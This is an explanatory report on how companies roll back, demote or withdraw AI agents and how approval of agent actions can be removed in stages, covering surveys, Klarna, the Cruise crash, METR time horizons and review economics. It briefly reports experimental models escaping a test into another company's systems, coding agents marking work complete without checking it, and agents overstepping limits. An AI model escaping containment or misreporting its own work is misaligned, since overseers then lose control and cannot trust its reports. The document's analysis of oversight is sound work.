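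Surveys and headlines often merge several different outcomes, though. Suppose the shop's refund agent has overpaid a few customers. The owner could:

- pause it, by switching it off for an afternoon, adding a limit and starting it again
- demote it, by keeping it in use but making a clerk approve every payment
- withdraw it, by going back to manual refunds with no date for its return
- cancel the project, perhaps before the agent has handled a single real refund.

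If the shop pauses its agent or reduces its autonomy, it still has a working agent. A cancelled project may have nothing to do with autonomy, because companies also cancel projects that cost too much or never worked.

### What the 74% counts

Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and voice services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries (Sinch, 2026). It reported that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer communications agent because of a governance failure. The share was 81% among organisations that said they had "fully mature guardrails".

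The question in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) was whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". A company would answer yes if it had permanently shut down its chatbot, or if it had once replaced a faulty update with the previous version, which is what "rolling back" usually means in software.

According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the survey also screened out organisations that were neither using AI in customer communications nor planning to, so a company that had tried an agent, shut it down and lost interest would not appear in the results. Of those that did appear, 98% were increasing their investment. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* nevertheless treats the 74% as a "high rate of failure".

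It is unclear which organisations the 74% describes. The press release applies it to all enterprises, but Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) applies it to organisations that had deployed an agent. About 62% of respondents had agents in live use. If the 74% is a share of that group, it is about 46% of the whole sample, and every organisation that reported a rollback still had at least one agent running when it answered the survey.

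The most common reason for a rollback was a leak of customer data, cited by 31% of organisations. Another 22% cited hallucination (a confident false statement by the model) or a risk to the brand, and 16% cited a lack of records showing what had gone wrong. These are probably shares of everyone who answered, although Sinch presents some of them as shares of rollbacks, because together with "other governance reason" they add up to only about 74%. Data leaks would then account for about four in ten rollbacks. The detailed percentages match whole numbers of people in a group of 101 (31 of them citing data leaks, for example), so the breakdown may cover only a small part of the sample.

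None of this shows that too much autonomy caused the rollbacks. Sinch's question doesn't distinguish agents that worked alone from agents whose messages a person approved first. A chatbot that takes no actions can still invent a refund policy, and a clerk may approve a reply without noticing that it contains another customer's address. The question also listed only governance failures as reasons, so a company that had dropped an agent because it was slow or expensive had no suitable answer to choose.

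### Why the best-governed companies report more rollbacks

Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, gives two conflicting interpretations of the 81%. The first is that governance isn't the solution, because otherwise the companies with the most mature governance would be less likely to roll back agents. The second is that these companies have better monitoring and so see failures sooner. If the second is right, the 81% isn't evidence for the first, because their governance may be working as intended. Carey (2026), in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*, notes that Sinch sells communications infrastructure and so has an interest in its broader conclusion that success depends most on that infrastructure.

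Better detection is a plausible explanation. Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders did (77% versus 69%), which suggests that the answer depends partly on who is in a position to know about a rollback. But this difference doesn't show who notices the failures that lead to rollbacks.

Well-governed companies may also be more likely to have rolled back an agent because they run more of them. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being rolled back, independently of the others. A company with 26 agents then has about a 74% chance of having rolled back at least one ($1-0.95^{26}$). With 32 agents the chance is about 81%, even though each agent is no more likely to be rolled back. Sinch found that in financial services, companies with more mature guardrails were much further along in deploying agents, which fits this explanation. However, the rollback rate for financial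 services as a whole was only 69%, so wider deployment can't explain all the variation.

Some companies may also have built their guardrails after a rollback. For example, a company might have rolled back an agent that leaked customer data in 2024, then spent 2025 building guardrails. It would report both mature guardrails and a past rollback, even if it had had no trouble since. The survey asked about guardrails in place when it was conducted and rollbacks at any time, so it can't show which came first.

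Finally, mature companies may find it easier to roll an agent back. Most companies in Salt Security's survey had to take a whole application offline to stop one agent. A company in that position might leave a mildly faulty agent running, while a better-prepared company would roll it back within minutes. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that the high rollback rate was almost a positive, because it meant companies wanted to get their agents right.

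Researchers would have to follow the same companies over time and count failures per agent to tell which of these explanations is right. Until they do, the 81% figure is weak evidence against guardrails. If better detection explains the figure, companies that report no rollbacks are more worrying, because they may be missing failures.

### How another survey found 2.5%

Jitterbit (2026), which sells software for connecting business systems, surveyed 1,501 IT decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Brazil. Only 2.5% described their AI automation results as "Negative ROI/Failure" (ROI is return on investment). Another 17.9% were breaking even or still experimenting, and nearly 78% reported moderate or high value.

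This is consistent with Sinch's result, because Jitterbit asked about the return on all of a company's projects together. The average respondent had 28 agents. At the 5% rate in the example above, about three-quarters of companies with that many agents would have rolled back at least one, even though 95% of their agents would never have needed it. A company can also roll back an agent, repair it and still make money from it.

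The two surveys also covered different kinds of company. All of Sinch's respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, but only 240 of Jitterbit's were in its largest size group, which starts at 500. Only 301 of Jitterbit's respondents, or 20%, said their companies had reached the stages at which AI carries out tasks by itself. The most common stage was using assistants that suggest actions for people to take. Many respondents at earlier stages still reported having "autonomous AI agents", so they probably understood the term loosely.

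The 2.5% figure probably also makes the projects look better than they were, because many respondents were presumably judging projects they had helped to choose. "Moderate value" included companies that had become more efficient but were still waiting for a financial return. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the return it promised, a much harder test than having some value.

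Jitterbit's survey is good evidence that few companies consider their AI projects failures overall. It does not report what share of agents companies have paused, demoted or withdrawn.

### Gartner's forecast and what has happened since

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident. Gartner's announcement includes no data or method to support the number. Because demotions count, the prediction could come true without any company giving up on agents. On a loose reading, it was already true when Gartner made it, since 74% of the companies in Sinch's survey had rolled back or shut down an agent.

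This forecast is easy to confuse with one Gartner made in June 2025, which Jitterbit quotes. Gartner predicted then that companies would cancel 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The percentage is the same, but the June 2025 figure is a share of projects, not companies, and two of the three reasons for cancelling have little to do with autonomy.

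Shiva Varma, an analyst at Gartner, says companies treat the governance of agents as "either locked down or fully trusted". Locking down simple agents slows people's work and encourages them to build their own agents in secret, while trusting agents with more autonomy too freely exposes the company to harm. Gartner recommends four levels instead: agents that only read information, agents that advise, agents that need approval for every action, and agents that act alone within limits.

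If Varma is right, this would explain how one incident could lead a company to withdraw its agent. A company with only two settings can only lock the agent down after an accident, whereas a company with four can move it down a level and keep using it. But many companies already seem to be somewhere between the two settings. In the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey, most respondents trusted agents with some kinds of work but not with everything. Those answers describe attitudes, though, and a company that trusts its agent only with routine tasks may still have given it a password with access to everything.

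The most relevant evidence since May comes from US banks that tightened limits on their agents rather than withdrawing them. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized banks were restricting the agents they had built for themselves. The banks were separating the agents from critical systems, denying them access to passwords, limiting how long they could work, and isolating test environments from daily operations. They were also planning how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down.

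The banks were reacting to accidents at other companies, chiefly one in which experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One source said this had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models, so some agents may never have been deployed. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and didn't say how many banks were involved. Most of the measures reduce the agents' access, and only the time limit clearly reduces their autonomy. The report therefore supports Gartner's view that companies would find their controls too weak, but the banks' measures don't count towards the 40%.

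In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that banks were also blocking outside agents from their customers' accounts. The dispute is over whose software may access an account, and the blocks did not involve any bank withdrawing its own agent.

### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the most famous example of a business that supposedly relied too much on AI and then cut back. In 2024 it said its customer service chatbot did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

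The reversal was much smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova reports that Klarna had hired two freelance customer service workers to test a new flexible-hours arrangement. A spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, still wasn't replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski soon denied that Klarna had retreated. In OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he says the agent was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month and that Klarna was giving it more work.

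By that November the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to Klarna's figures in Customer Experience Dive (2025). Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier, but this doesn't disprove the savings, because the number of active customers grew by 32%. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wondered whether Klarna had presented its savings with its stock market listing in mind.

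Klarna has continued in the same direction since. Klarna (2026) reported service and operations costs of $58 million for the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. On 17 November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced an assistant that finds products and buys them for customers, which involves much more autonomy than answering questions.

It is also unclear whether Klarna's original problem was too much autonomy. Leggett says customers complained that the agent gave generic answers and couldn't answer complicated questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, found that it recited the documentation and quickly passed him to a person. Klarna needed people to handle the cases the agent couldn't, and having a person approve the agent's replies would not have met that need.

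In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them tied to a new AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot was reducing calls to staff, but according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, call volumes were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and weeks later the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 jobs. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide they were no longer needed.

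The bank should have been cautious about cutting 45 jobs, given its own figures. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, it claimed a reduction of 2,000 calls a week. That is about 44 calls per job, or nine per working day. Call centre staff usually handle several times as many, so the claimed reduction would have justified far fewer cuts unless these calls were unusually long.

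None of these accounts mentions the bank withdrawing the voice bot. The bank restored the jobs and let the workers stay, move to another role or leave. The case therefore shows that the bank overestimated how much work the agent would take over, a mistake companies can make however closely people supervise an agent.

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank both had trouble with staffing, which affects whether a company can demote an agent at all. If the refunds shop has dismissed its clerks, nobody is left to approve payments, and the owner has to choose between keeping a faulty agent and stopping refunds. When Sinch asked about the main effect of an agent's failure, the most common answer was a surge of work for human support staff (35%).

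Companies have withdrawn agents from customer service. McDonald's ended a trial of AI ordering at its drive-throughs, during which, Ivanova recounts, the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. But the trial had lasted three years, so its end was hardly a sudden loss of trust after one mistake.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), is the closest example of an organisation withdrawing its agents because of an incident. One of its cars, with no human driver on board, badly injured a woman, and 14 months later GM stopped funding the business. A taxi is very different from an agent that edits files, but regulators and outside investigators examined this case in far more detail than anyone has examined a case of an agent deleting a database.

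On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a routine to pull over out of traffic. The taxi dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

What followed included almost every outcome that surveys tend to merge:

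| Date | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars but still allowed tests with a safety driver | Demotion |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States | Pause |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their software | Repair |
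| Spring 2024 | Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix, first with people driving and then with safety drivers supervising | Return at a lower level |
| December 2024 | GM ended its funding of the taxi business | Cancelled project |

The lack of a driver contributed to the dragging. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

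It is harder to judge whether Cruise had removed the driver too soon. Its cars had covered about five million miles without one. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the cars would probably have driven five million miles without such a crash even with the fault present, and Cruise could not have afforded enough driving to expose the fault reliably. It could instead have limited the damage by making the car stay where it was after any collision with a person until somebody had checked. Cruise removed the driver without this safeguard, and by that standard it did so too soon, despite the long record.

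Cruise's dealings with regulators then made its position much worse. The DMV's two main grounds for the suspension were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown officials the video only up to the moment the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the whole video but that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. It also found that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

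Cruise also omitted the dragging from reports to the federal road safety agency. It later paid the agency $1.5 million. It paid a further $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report.

Cruise corrected the software in about five weeks, but more than a year later it still hadn't resumed its driverless taxi service. Distrust probably explains more of that delay than the software fault does. But regulators might have insisted on a long review after any injury this serious, and they already had doubts about Cruise. The DMV had asked it to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine.

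Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept running driverless cars in the same city under the same regulators, so an accident involving one company's cars didn't make driverless taxis unacceptable in general. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, attributes Waymo's success partly to remote staff who advise a car when it is unsure what to do. Brown contrasts this with Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and says the programme was shut down as a result. But Uber closed its Arizona operation, resumed tests in Pittsburgh nine months later and sold the business in 2020. The test car also had a safety driver, who was watching a video on a phone, so the crash is better evidence of how supervision fails than of what happens without it.

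Autonomy explains the injury much better than it explains GM's decision to end the taxi business. GM attributed that decision to the time and money it would take to expand and to growing competition. It had already spent more than $10 billion, and the fines were trivial by comparison. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own driverless car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable crash, so GM might well have given up on taxis anyway. But the crash and the dispute with regulators set Cruise back a year while Waymo was expanding, which must have made the investment harder to defend.

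GM kept the technology and moved Cruise's work into Super Cruise, a system for private cars that steers by itself on some roads while the driver watches. In October 2025, GM announced plans for a 2028 model that would let drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways.

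## How can approval be removed in stages, and on what evidence?

Five million driverless miles didn't expose the fault in Cruise's cars, and most organisations will have far less evidence when they decide whether to stop approving an agent's actions. They can still decide sensibly if they know how little a clean record proves and how much a mistake would harm them.

### What a clean record proves

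Small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$, which is about 61% for 50 steps at 99% each. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks without an error, an agent would have to get no more than about one step in 5,000 wrong.

Steps are rarely independent in practice, and errors often cluster in certain kinds of task, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of its tasks but gets one step in ten wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of its 50-step tasks without an error. Agents can also detect and correct their own mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always ruin a task.

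An early error can also raise the chance of later ones, so the formula is too optimistic. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate on later steps in models that answered without reasoning first. A model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly accurate even at its hundredth turn.

Each step may also be harder in a long task. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed twelve benchmark studies of agents that work with maps and satellite images. In one study, agents succeeded on every task that needed a single tool but on only about 32–70% of tasks that needed ten, depending on how the researchers prompted them. Applying $p^n$ to the single-tool rate would have predicted 100%. The formula is a useful warning about long tasks, but a company has to test an agent on 50-step tasks to know how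 well it does on them.

The number of tests matters as much as their length. If an agent's true failure rate is $r$, its chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the $3/n$ rule, so 300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 actions a month, a 1% rate would still mean 100 failures a month.

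The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If checkers catch only a fraction $c$ of failures, the bound rises to $3/(cn)$. With a catch rate of 14%, about what Anthropic's testers achieved, 300 approvals without a refusal would be consistent with a failure rate of 7%. The runs also have to resemble the work the agent will do, since 300 refunds for late parcels provide almost no evidence about how it will handle refunds for broken mixers.

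### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of how agents cope with long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks, mostly by hiring people to do them. It runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times in five. METR (2026) gives the general formula as

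$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply the curve falls.

In March, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the number literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The same model's 80% horizon was only about an hour. Models have improved a lot since, but METR's tasks have not kept up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

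The trend is more certain than the individual values. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's suite has only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and Cotra notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

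Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show that an agent was ready to work without approval. On tasks as long as its 80% horizon, an agent fails about one in five, which few companies would accept for refunds. A 99% horizon would be more relevant, but METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a rough estimate of two minutes. That is well outside the range where the curve is trustworthy, but it shows how much shorter a horizon can be when an agent must almost always succeed.

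A horizon also averages over tasks that an agent handles very differently. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can find out which tasks are in the reliable third could hand those over and keep the others, but the published horizon doesn't identify them. The horizon is also hard to convert into a risk per step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that this would require knowing whether long tasks begin much like short ones, which is an open empirical question.

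METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most real work, and they are scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of METR's 80% horizon with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work. The estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam derived the METR estimates from a different index of model capability rather than from METR's own tests, and the companies' tasks may be unusually hard. Still, it is difficult to explain such a large gap by these two problems alone.

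The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) vary just as much between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Time horizons can help a company choose which tasks to test, but they can't replace tests on its own work and don't measure damage.

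### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month. One in 1,000 does harm, and each harmful action costs $2,000. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends 20 seconds on each action, so review takes about 56 hours and costs about $3,333 a month. Without review, the ten harmful actions would cost $20,000 a month. Review therefore pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than about 17% of the harmful actions.

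A reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would save the company $2,720 a month, which is $613 less than the review costs. One who caught 66%, like the players in the browser game, would leave the company nearly $10,000 a month better off. Whether review saves money therefore depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which most companies have never measured.

The harm rate matters just as much. If one action in 100 is harmful, review would pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only 1.7% of the harmful actions. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the expected harm is only $2,000 a month, so even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved. Either rate is still possible after 300 clean runs.

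Reviewing only the risky actions changes the answer considerably. Suppose a filter picks out the 500 riskiest actions each month, including eight of the ten harmful ones.

| What the reviewer checks | Monthly cost of review | Harm among those actions | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions, 20 seconds each | $3,333 | $20,000 | 17% |
| The riskiest 500, 20 seconds each | $167 | $16,000 | 1% |
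| The riskiest 500, two minutes each | $1,000 | $16,000 | 6% |

Two minutes is long enough to open the order and look at the photo, so the catch rate should rise as well. If it reached 50%, the company would prevent $8,000 of harm for $1,000 of review. It would still suffer the $4,000 of harm the filter missed, and it should check a few of the actions the filter passed to see whether that figure is right.

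A small chance of a very large loss can make review look like an easy choice on cost alone. Suppose each action also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something worth $5 million. That adds $50,000 to the expected monthly loss, so reviewing everything now breaks even at a catch rate of about 5%.

But review would still leave the company badly exposed. A reviewer who catches half of such actions would reduce the chance of the $5 million loss from about 11% a year to about 6%. If losing $5 million would close the company, neither risk is acceptable. The company should take away the permission that the action needs, or make the loss recoverable. It can then decide how much review to pay for based on the ordinary $2,000 mistakes.

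### Five stages of a handover

A company can remove approval gradually, one kind of action at a time, and gather the evidence for each step during the one before it. For the kitchen shop's refund agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | The agent | The clerk | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Works through old requests and can't change anything | Compares its answers with the shop's past decisions | A low error rate over thousands of old requests |
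| Propose | Suggests an answer to each new request | Decides and pays | Close agreement, with an explanation for every serious difference |
| Act with approval | Prepares each payment, which the software holds | Releases or refuses it | Few justified refusals from a clerk who catches planted errors |
| Act with sampled checks | Pays sums under $100 after a short delay | Checks a random sample and anything unusual | A steady error rate over thousands of payments |
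| Act within limits | Pays alone up to a daily total | Handles exceptions and alerts | Continued monitoring, since the permission can lapse |

Angelidis and colleagues propose a similar sequence for agents that map disasters from satellite images. The agent would first take benchmark tests, then map past emergencies in a replay, then map live emergencies without anyone using its maps, and then enter normal use under the existing quality checks. It could work without approval only after that, and only on subtasks where errors are easy to spot and have minor consequences.

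Replaying old cases is the quickest way to get a large sample. The shop handles about 200 requests a day, so 15 working days of records contain about 3,000, which the agent could probably process in an afternoon. If it made no mistakes, the shop would know that the agent's error rate on such requests was below about one in 1,000. However, the old decisions may be wrong, so a person has to check each disagreement before counting it as the agent's error. A replay also can't show how customers would respond to what the agent writes.

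At the propose stage, the clerk should decide each case before seeing the agent's suggestion. Otherwise, the two may agree only because the clerk has started to copy the agent.

Tests at these early stages should include requests the agent should decline, such as one with an order number that doesn't exist. Only three of the twelve studies that Angelidis and colleagues examined included impossible tasks. In one of the three, the model that did best on the solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, the lowest share of any model, while another rejected 90%. Accuracy on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will decline the requests it should.

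They also recommend repeating each task and estimating the chance that an agent gets it right $k$ times in a row. If the agent gets a task right in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has an estimated 22% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The average success rate of 80% doesn't show this inconsistency, which matters when an agent handles the same kind of refund every morning.

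At every stage, someone other than the agent has to establish whether the work succeeded. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions with coding agents. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. When agents marked a to-do item complete after editing, 57.8% of the time they did so with no proof since the edit. A company that counted those items as successes would be giving its agent more autonomy based on the agent's own reports.

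Checking a random sample of actions is a good way to detect a sudden deterioration but a poor way to find rare harm. Suppose the company in the break-even example checks 500 of its 10,000 actions each month. At the usual rate of one harmful action in 1,000, the sample has only about a 39% chance of containing any, so even a careful reviewer could easily find nothing for months. If a bad update raised the rate to one in 50, the sample would contain about ten harmful actions, and even a mediocre reviewer would probably notice. Random checks should supplement limits on what the agent can do, because they will rarely catch a single disastrous payment.

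*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers that already separates kinds of action in this way. For each class of situation, the operator can set each agent to suggest, to act after approval or to act automatically. Automatic action is limited to reversible steps authorised in advance, and anything irreversible or critical to safety goes to a dispatcher. In the current prototype, only the autonomy settings enforce these limits. An independent layer of safety rules has been designed but not built, so one wrong setting could remove the protection, as a misconfigured role seems to have done at Amazon.

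### Promotion and demotion in *The Digital Apprentice*

Stages are only useful if a company has rules for moving between them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out some of the most explicit rules. Its agent has a separate tier for each skill. The agent begins by observing, then writes drafts in a sandbox where a person reviews everything, then produces work that a person must approve before it has any outside effect. At the top tier, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person handles exceptions.

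Moving from observation to the sandbox requires only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion works as follows:

1. The system takes a window of consecutive outputs for one skill and calculates the correction rate, the share that a person had to correct.
2. The rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier.
3. The rate must also be at or below a fixed threshold.
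4. If the company has a validated program for scoring quality, a set proportion of the outputs must reach a minimum score.
5. A person must authorise the promotion, and the system records it. The agent can't promote itself.

Suppose the shop uses windows of 200 refunds and a correction threshold of 2%, and the clerk corrects 14, 9, 5 and 3 refunds in successive windows. The latest correction rate, 1.5%, is below both the threshold and the 7% rate three windows earlier, so the owner may now promote the agent.

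The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a separate demotion threshold, or when the agent meets material too different from what it has seen before. To regain the higher level, the agent must pass every test again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary promotion can lose the shop money, which is worse than wasting some of a clerk's time.

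Requiring the correction rate to have fallen before promotion would block the best agents. If the clerk has corrected nothing in four windows, the rate is already zero and can't fall, so the agent can never be promoted. A company could fix this by dropping the requirement once the rate is low enough.

The windows may also be too small to show whether the agent's true correction rate is below the threshold. With three corrections in 200 refunds, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3.9%, almost twice the example's threshold. Small windows also cause false alarms. If the true correction rate is 1% and the shop demotes the agent whenever a day's 200 refunds need more than four corrections, it will demote the agent by chance on about one day in 20. Weber and Taneja chose a rate-based trigger to keep ordinary noise from moving an agent up and down, but this works only with large windows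 or a demotion threshold well above the agent's normal rate.

A correction rate also gives every correction equal weight, so fixing a misspelled name counts as much as fixing a $9,000 refund for a $90 toaster. For consequential actions, a single serious error should be enough to demote the agent, even if its correction rate is low.

The most serious weakness, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. They recommend occasionally adding known errors to the work to test whether the reviewer catches them. This testing matters even more at the top tier, where a person sees only exceptions. Corrections would fall there simply because fewer people were looking, and the company would have little evidence for applying the demotion rule unless it kept checking a random sample.

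*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, has the same problem in a stronger form. The design promotes an agent partly on the share of incidents it resolves correctly without human intervention, and reviews it for demotion when people override it often. If tired engineers stop intervening, they remove the main trigger for demotion. The agent's success rate may also rise, unless somebody checks the repairs independently.

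When quality falls, Weber and Taneja want the system to identify the cause before responding. If the agent has got worse, they recommend restoring the earlier version and reviewing more of its work. But the expert it learned from may have changed methods, or the company may have changed how it scores quality. For example, a refund agent would suddenly seem to get worse if the owner introduced a more generous returns policy without telling it.

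Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, but no agent gained or lost autonomy in it, so it didn't test the promotion or demotion rules. One model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers from zero to one. Teaching the system an expert's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The score fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned to 0.957 after a switch to a different way of generating answers. The pilot suggests that software can detect a change in quality and respond to it, but the researchers reported no confidence intervals.

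### Earned hours and outside certificates

Eide and Holt (2026) propose a scheme for robots that is based on time instead of outputs. In *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance, unrelated to the TrustX framework), each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site. In their worked example, a robot that serves people in an institution such as a care home can earn conditional autonomy after at least 400 supervised hours. In that time, people must have intervened no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours, the robot must have followed its fallback procedure in at least 98% of exceptional situations, and no injury or near-miss incident may remain unresolved.

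If the robot later misses its targets, the system suspends the permission and lowers it by one level without human approval. A minor injury or near miss also suspends it automatically. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes the permission.

The limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours, but 400 hours is too short to show that a robot meets the limit. Even with no interventions in that time, the 95% upper bound on the robot's intervention rate is 3 in 400 hours, or 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. The robot would need 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt describe their numbers as informed proposals that nobody has validated, and this one should probably change.

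For software agents, Weber and Taneja's windows of outputs are a better unit than hours. Eide and Holt handle severity better, since they let one injury end a permission however good the average is. They also limit where evidence counts, so a record from a care home can't justify autonomy in a private house. Under their scheme, a robot that keeps learning on site can't reach as high a level of autonomy as one whose software is fixed. Summer Yue's small test inbox is a good argument for limiting where evidence counts for software agents too.

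In both schemes, the organisation that benefits from the handover, or someone working for it, approves the promotion. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would involve an outsider. A certificate sets only the maximum level of autonomy, so a company could still run the agent at a lower level and use its own rules for promoting it up to that maximum.

Certificates and internal demotion rules would catch different problems. If the shop gave its agent a new tool for editing suppliers' bank details, the certificate could lapse that day, but the correction rate would stay low until the agent misused the tool. If customers started sending forged photos, the certificate would remain valid, but the correction rate would rise as long as somebody noticed the forgeries.

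The main difficulty is keeping a certificate current. Zhang and colleagues found in tests that the software around a model affected how often it overstepped, which supports tying a certificate to the whole combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. But companies change prompts and models often, and if every change needed a new examination, they would either postpone useful repairs or ignore the certificate. A workable scheme would have to specify which changes are small enough not to need a new test. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* goes further and argues that an agent's authority should depend continuously on current evidence and operating conditions, particularly if the agent learns or modifies itself in use.

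None of these proposals has the kind of evidence that it demands of agents.

| Proposal | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Detecting and recovering from a fall in quality, in a small pilot | The rules for promotion and demotion |
| Eide and Holt | Nothing yet in the field | The hours, limits and automatic suspension |
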